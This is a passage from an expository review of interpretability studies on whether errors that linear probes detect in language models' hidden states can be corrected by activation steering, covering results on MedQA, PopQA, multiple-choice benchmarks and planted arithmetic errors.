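This makes it harder to separate the two accounts of an error. Suppose the hidden states at the end of Jake's solution encode that the steps are out of order. The grader then computes 19 itself and writes that the student's values all match. By the time it reaches the verdict, its hidden state may reflect the matching values and barely encode the order. The error would then count as a decision-time failure if we judge by the earlier states, but as a representational one if we judge by the state at the verdict.

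We therefore have to specify the token position to which a diagnosis applies. A failed probe just before the verdict would not show that the whole network had lost the distinction, because the model can still attend from that position to the states at the student's solution, where the information remains. The verdict may be wrong because the model stops using those states, or because the text it has written since then has more influence.

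Researchers could adapt Zhang and colleagues' exchange of reasoning to find out why a model accepted a flawed solution. They would replace the first half of the model's reasoning with a line-by-line check of the solution that gives no verdict. If the model then rejected the solution, the opening text it originally wrote would have caused much of the error. If it still accepted the solution, the error would more likely come from how the model represents the flaw or what it counts as a flaw.

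## Errors that can be read but not corrected: steering in medical and factual questions

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested whether errors that a probe can detect from a model's hidden state can be corrected by pushing that state the other way. The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The probe detected errors moderately well, but the steering did not improve the answers.

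### Wrong answers to questions the model usually gets right

Liu sampled ten step-by-step answers to each of 10,178 questions, and labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if it was longer than 200 tokens and at least six of the ten answers to that question were correct. More than 99% of wrong answers were that long, so the label effectively means a wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right. It applied to 31% of the wrong answers. Most of the others involved wrong medical facts or faulty logic.

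The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the finished answer to distinguish overthinking from these other errors. Its accuracy was 71.6%, which the paper's abstract mislabels as balanced accuracy. Always guessing "other error" would score 66.7%. Balanced accuracy, which gives the two groups equal weight, was 62.3%, and the AUC was 0.672. The probe identified only 34% of the overthinking cases. A second probe, which distinguished overthinking errors from correct answers to the same questions, did better, with 81.5% accuracy.

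A direction that marks an answer as wrong could steer the model away from that answer, but neither probe identifies which other option is right. The signal also appears late. A probe applied at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, scored 54.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Twenty-nine attempts at steering

Liu tried 29 steering configurations on 1,273 test questions. Many added a vector pointing from the average state after one type of error to the average state after a correct answer. Others used the probe's weights, several layers, several directions at once, or vectors computed at the end of the question. The table includes some of these and two other kinds of edit.

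| Change to the hidden states | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vector for the detected type of error, one layer | −0.2 |
| The same, three layers | +0.2 |
| The same, five layers | −1.6 |
| Vectors from the end of the question, four versions | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| Vector shared by all types of error | −12.1 |
| Overthinking direction erased | −3.6 |
| Random direction erased, average of ten | +0.3 |
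| Small neural network trained to edit the state | +2.8 |

Each test had only about a 20% chance of detecting an effect of the size Liu was looking for, but Liu argues that 29 results near zero would be almost impossible if steering added 2.5 points. This argument treats the tests as independent, although they used the same questions and many used related vectors. Still, Qwen2.5-7B showed no improvement in nine further configurations, and neither did Llama on 300 science questions.

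The steering was strong enough to change 38% to 56% of the answers in the three conditions that Liu examined in detail, and the answers drifted towards one option letter. The probe's confidence on a question did not predict whether steering would help with it.

Liu's explanation is that the overthinking direction is entangled with computation the model needs. About 88% of the squared length of a typical error vector lay along a direction shared by all types of error. Erasing the overthinking direction also did more damage than erasing random ones, though the 3.6-point loss put the result only about two standard deviations below the average for random directions. Liu calls this erasure LEACE in the abstract but says in a footnote that it was a simpler method and that full LEACE remains untested. Liu also acknowledges that the direction may itself be part of correct reasoning, in which case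 removing it would do harm.

Steering may also have failed because of where the vectors were measured. Liu computed most of them from states after a finished answer, then added them while the model was still writing. Vectors computed at the end of the question were nearly at right angles to these, with cosines of at most 0.17, so the relevant direction changes between positions. A vector that separates finished answers may therefore have little to do with the step at which the reasoning goes wrong.

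Sampling again worked much better than steering. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points to 72.7%. This corrects every overthinking error, because these are by definition errors on questions where most of the samples are right. The model can evidently answer these questions correctly but makes a mistake in a particular attempt. These mistakes vary, and a steering vector that is the same for every question is poorly suited to correcting them.

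### The best direction for reading and the best for changing

A probe's direction can also be a poor choice for steering for purely geometrical reasons. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compare two directions that researchers often use for both purposes. One is the plain difference in means, Δ, between two classes such as true and false answers. The other is

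*w* = Σ⁻¹Δ

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in a hidden state vary, separately and together, within each class. If both classes follow bell curves with the same covariance, no direction separates them better than *w*.

Suppose that a hidden state contains just two numbers and that the class averages differ by (1, 0). Within each class, both numbers have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The formula then gives

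Σ⁻¹Δ = (1, −0.9) / 0.19

so the best probe points along (1, −0.9), about 42 degrees from the plain difference.

The second number has the same average in both classes, but it shares most of its random variation with the first. Subtracting 0.9 times the second number from the first therefore cancels much of the noise. The class averages still differ by 1, while the standard deviation of the score falls from 1 to 0.44. As a result, the best probe separates the classes 2.3 times as well as the plain difference, and the AUC rises from 0.76 to 0.95.

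The second number causes a problem for steering. Adding (1, 0) to a state moves it to the corresponding place in the other class. Adding (1, −0.9) changes the first number by the same amount but also lowers the second by 0.9, which is not part of the difference between the classes. For a given first number, the second normally has a standard deviation of only 0.44, so the edited state ends up about two standard deviations from where one would expect it. Later layers may respond to such an unusual state in ways unrelated to the concept.

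The geometry alone does not prove that the plain difference steers better, because steering depends on how the later layers read the state. If they read it along (1, −0.9), a push of a given length would have its greatest effect in that direction. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured the effects in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They tested 14 directions, ranging from the probe's direction to the plain difference, and adjusted the pushes so that all of them disturbed the models' predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

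In all three models, the best steering direction was closer to the plain difference than the best probing direction was. For truthfulness, the best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.97, but steering along them changed the margin between true and false answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the plain difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the plain difference, and some intermediate directions steered better than either.

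The size of the effect depends on the setup. When Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering, the advantage of intermediate directions for sentiment shrank or disappeared. With matching texts in Gemma, a direction near the best probe for truthfulness steered 1.3 times as strongly as the plain difference, mainly because the plain difference had become much less effective. They measured changes in margins, which can occur without changing any answers.

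This geometry can explain at most part of Liu's result. The probe weights may have failed as steering vectors because their cosine similarities with the plain differences were only 0.23 to 0.54, but Liu also steered with the plain differences, and that didn't help either.

### Steering towards "I don't know"

Sadeghi and Becker also tried steering on 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA benchmark, and allowed the model to answer "I don't know". For each question, they collected the model's greedy answer and five sampled answers. If none of the six was correct, they called the error *uncertain* when at most two samples repeated the greedy answer and *confident* when at least four did. They then steered from questions with at least one correct answer towards questions with none.

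| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors: rise in "I don't know" | 44 points | 30 points | 18 points |
| Confident errors: rise in "I don't know" | 5 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| Correct answers: rise in "I don't know" | 7 points | 3 points | 1 point |
| Correct answer among the samples: errors corrected | 11% | 3% | 3% |
| The same, random direction | 6% | 6% | 9% |

The steering turned many uncertain errors into abstentions and lost few correct answers. It rarely produced the right answer, even when one of the five samples had contained it. Each model had only 33 to 71 such questions, so 11% is about eight questions and 3% is one.

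But we should not expect this vector to produce right answers. The models abstained on most questions, so the group with no correct answer consisted mainly of abstentions, and the vector mostly pointed towards declining to answer. Steering with it is therefore a poor test of whether a model could retrieve the fact.

Liu found a similar use for a probe that estimates whether a finished answer is correct. If the model answered only the 60% of questions with the highest probe scores, accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. The probe's AUC on the test questions was a modest 0.610. This was higher than five measures based on a single ordinary answer, the best of which reached 0.569, but lower than the 0.635 from asking the model for a confidence percentage. Deciding when to withhold an answer is also much easier than correcting it, since it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

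### Writing the probe's answer into the hidden state

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) had much more success with a method called KAPPA, described in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. They trained two linear probes on the model's hidden state just before it names an option. The *knowledge probe* predicts the right option, and the *prediction probe* predicts the option the model will choose. Each probe gives one score per option, and the directions in its weights define a subspace, which the paper calls the knowledge subspace for the first probe and the prediction subspace for the second.

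KAPPA changes the hidden state so that the scores in the prediction subspace follow those in the knowledge subspace. Write *k* for the knowledge scores, *p* for the prediction scores and *W* for the matrix of the prediction probe's weights. The edited state is

*h*′ = *h* + *W*(*W*ᵀ*W*)⁻¹(α*k* − *p*)

This edit is the smallest change that makes the prediction probe's scores equal α times the knowledge probe's scores, and it leaves everything outside the prediction subspace unchanged. With α = 1, the two sets of scores would match. Park and colleagues instead set α to 30 when editing one layer and 10 when editing several, so the method also amplifies the knowledge probe's preference. Suppose the knowledge probe scores option B 0.2 above option A, while the prediction probe scores A above B by 2. With α = 30, the edit puts B ahead by 6 on the prediction probe.

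The next table gives accuracy before and after editing six layers, along with the accuracy of the knowledge probe itself.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B: before | After | Probe | Qwen2.5-7B: before | After | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% | 83.2% | 85.5% | 92.5% |
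| BBH-Algorithmic (logic and tracking) | 45.1% | 50.1% | 50.7% | 51.0% | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% | 47.8% | 49.2% | 50.3% |

Unlike Liu's vectors, the edit differs from question to question and favours a particular option. That probably explains much of its success, although a fixed vector also raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA, to 62.3%. KAPPA's advantage persisted in larger models. With a higher α, it raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 79.5% to 84.0%.

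KAPPA makes the model follow the probe, so its gains depend on the probe being more accurate than the model. On tests of general and scientific knowledge, the knowledge probe was barely better than the model, and KAPPA made little difference. On the GSM8k questions, the probe for Qwen3-14B was right 56.6% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the model. Editing one layer raised the model's agreement with the probe from 63.5% to 73.8% but lowered its accuracy to 53.0%.

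Some of the improvement may also come from the probe's training on thousands of labelled questions, from which it can learn how often each option is correct. In about half of the BBQ questions, the correct answer is that the text does not give enough information. Llama chose that option in only 13% to 27% of cases, and the knowledge probes chose it in 38% to 51%. Part of the gain may therefore be similar to the gain from the threshold repair for YES and NO answers, which needs no access to hidden states.

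Park and colleagues attribute the gap to misalignment between the two subspaces. In late layers, the subspaces were nearly at right angles, and benchmarks with larger angles tended to have larger gaps. Across eight benchmarks, the rank correlation between angle and gap was 0.976 for Llama and 0.619 for Qwen, though the Qwen result was not statistically significant. In their conference slides, they add that the two probes' scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.68 on benchmarks with large gaps and at 0.97 to 0.99 on those with small gaps.

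But the method itself produces some relation of this kind. If the knowledge probe agrees with the model on nearly every question, it is almost the same classifier as the prediction probe, so their weights should be similar, and the weights should differ more as disagreement increases. The angle is therefore partly another measure of the disagreement, and the correlation does not show that misaligned subspaces cause the errors.

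The method transferred only partially between datasets, mostly where they required similar skills. It had little effect when the models answered in their own words: Qwen2.5-7B rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA and fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8k. The unedited GSM8k score of 91.6% compares with 47.8% in the multiple-choice format, so letting the model write freely helped far more on these problems than correcting its hidden states.

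### A detected error that did not cause the wrong answer

Goel and colleagues planted errors in chains of arithmetic, and their results show why detecting an error may not help to correct an answer. The wrong values were off by one, ten times too large, or the result of using the wrong operation, unit or percentage. A probe trained on four of these types detected the fifth with an AUC of at least 0.916, so it was not relying only on patterns specific to each type.

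The models almost never mentioned a problem. When Goel and colleagues required a confidence score, the models gave scores mostly near the top or bottom of the scale, and the error rate was about the same at both ends.

The interventions took place in the text rather than in the hidden states. When the probe detected an error, the researchers did one of three things:

- They asked the model to recheck its work, which changed no outcomes in Qwen2.5-3B.
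- They had the model redo the previous step. Across 65 problems, this rescued 21 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-3B and spoiled 16 correct ones.
- They sampled several continuations and kept the one whose hidden state looked least faulty to the probe. This rescued four answers and spoiled one in Qwen2.5-3B, and rescued four and spoiled none in Llama-3.1-8B.

After the step was redone, the probe detected an error in 32–39% of cases, down from nearly all, without a matching gain in accuracy. This is probably because the planted errors caused few of the wrong answers. The models solved only 23–31% of the problems even without a planted error, so removing one often left a problem the model could not solve anyway. This also weakens the finding that the probe could not predict which planted errors would make the final answer wrong. Qwen3-4B's accuracy figures correspond to 25 correct answers out of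 86 without a planted error and 24 with one, which leaves very few such cases to predict.

Goel and colleagues also report that switching on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode cut its accuracy on problems with planted errors from 27.9% to 1.2%, while the probe worked as well as before. But accuracy on the clean problems also fell, from 29.1% to 12.8%, and the outputs averaged about 90 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning mode. A length limit may have cut off many answers, so the result is weak evidence that reasoning widens the gap between what a probe can detect and what a model answers.

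### What a correction shows about the cause

A successful correction shows that the layers after the edit can turn the changed state into the right answer. It does not show that the original error arose at the site of the edit, because the edit may bring in the answer from outside. KAPPA does this in part, since its knowledge probe was trained on labelled questions and the edit amplifies the probe's choice. A useful control would replace the probe's choices with those of an equally accurate classifier that had seen only the text. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would show that the prediction subspace controls the output, but not that the model already had the right answer.

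The evidence is stronger when the edit contains no information about the answer to the particular question, as when Zhou and colleagues corrected negation errors by restricting attention in late layers. Counting the correct answers that an edit makes wrong is also important, because the steering that removed most of the belief bias from syllogisms introduced nearly as many other errors.

A failed correction proves less, because the direction, layer, position or strength may have been wrong. In Liu's study, a small network trained on the same kind of examples gained 2.8 points where fixed vectors gained nothing. That result needs repeating, but it shows that other edits may work when fixed vectors fail. Liu confirmed that the same code could steer refusals, which rules out a simple programming fault. But one direction can make a model refuse many different requests, whereas correcting medical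 answers requires a different change for each question.

When steering fails to correct an answer, researchers can draw conclusions about the cause only if they show that the edit had the intended effect inside the network. They could train a new probe on a later layer and check whether the edited property changed there too. If it did and the answer stayed the same, the remaining layers probably do not use that property in the form the probe reads.

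Researchers could also take an incorrect answer from Liu's samples, cut it off after each sentence, and have the model continue several times from each point. A sharp drop in the share of correct continuations would mark the sentence where the reasoning went wrong. Steering just before that sentence, with vectors computed at the same point, would be a fairer test of whether the error can be corrected than adding one vector throughout the answer.
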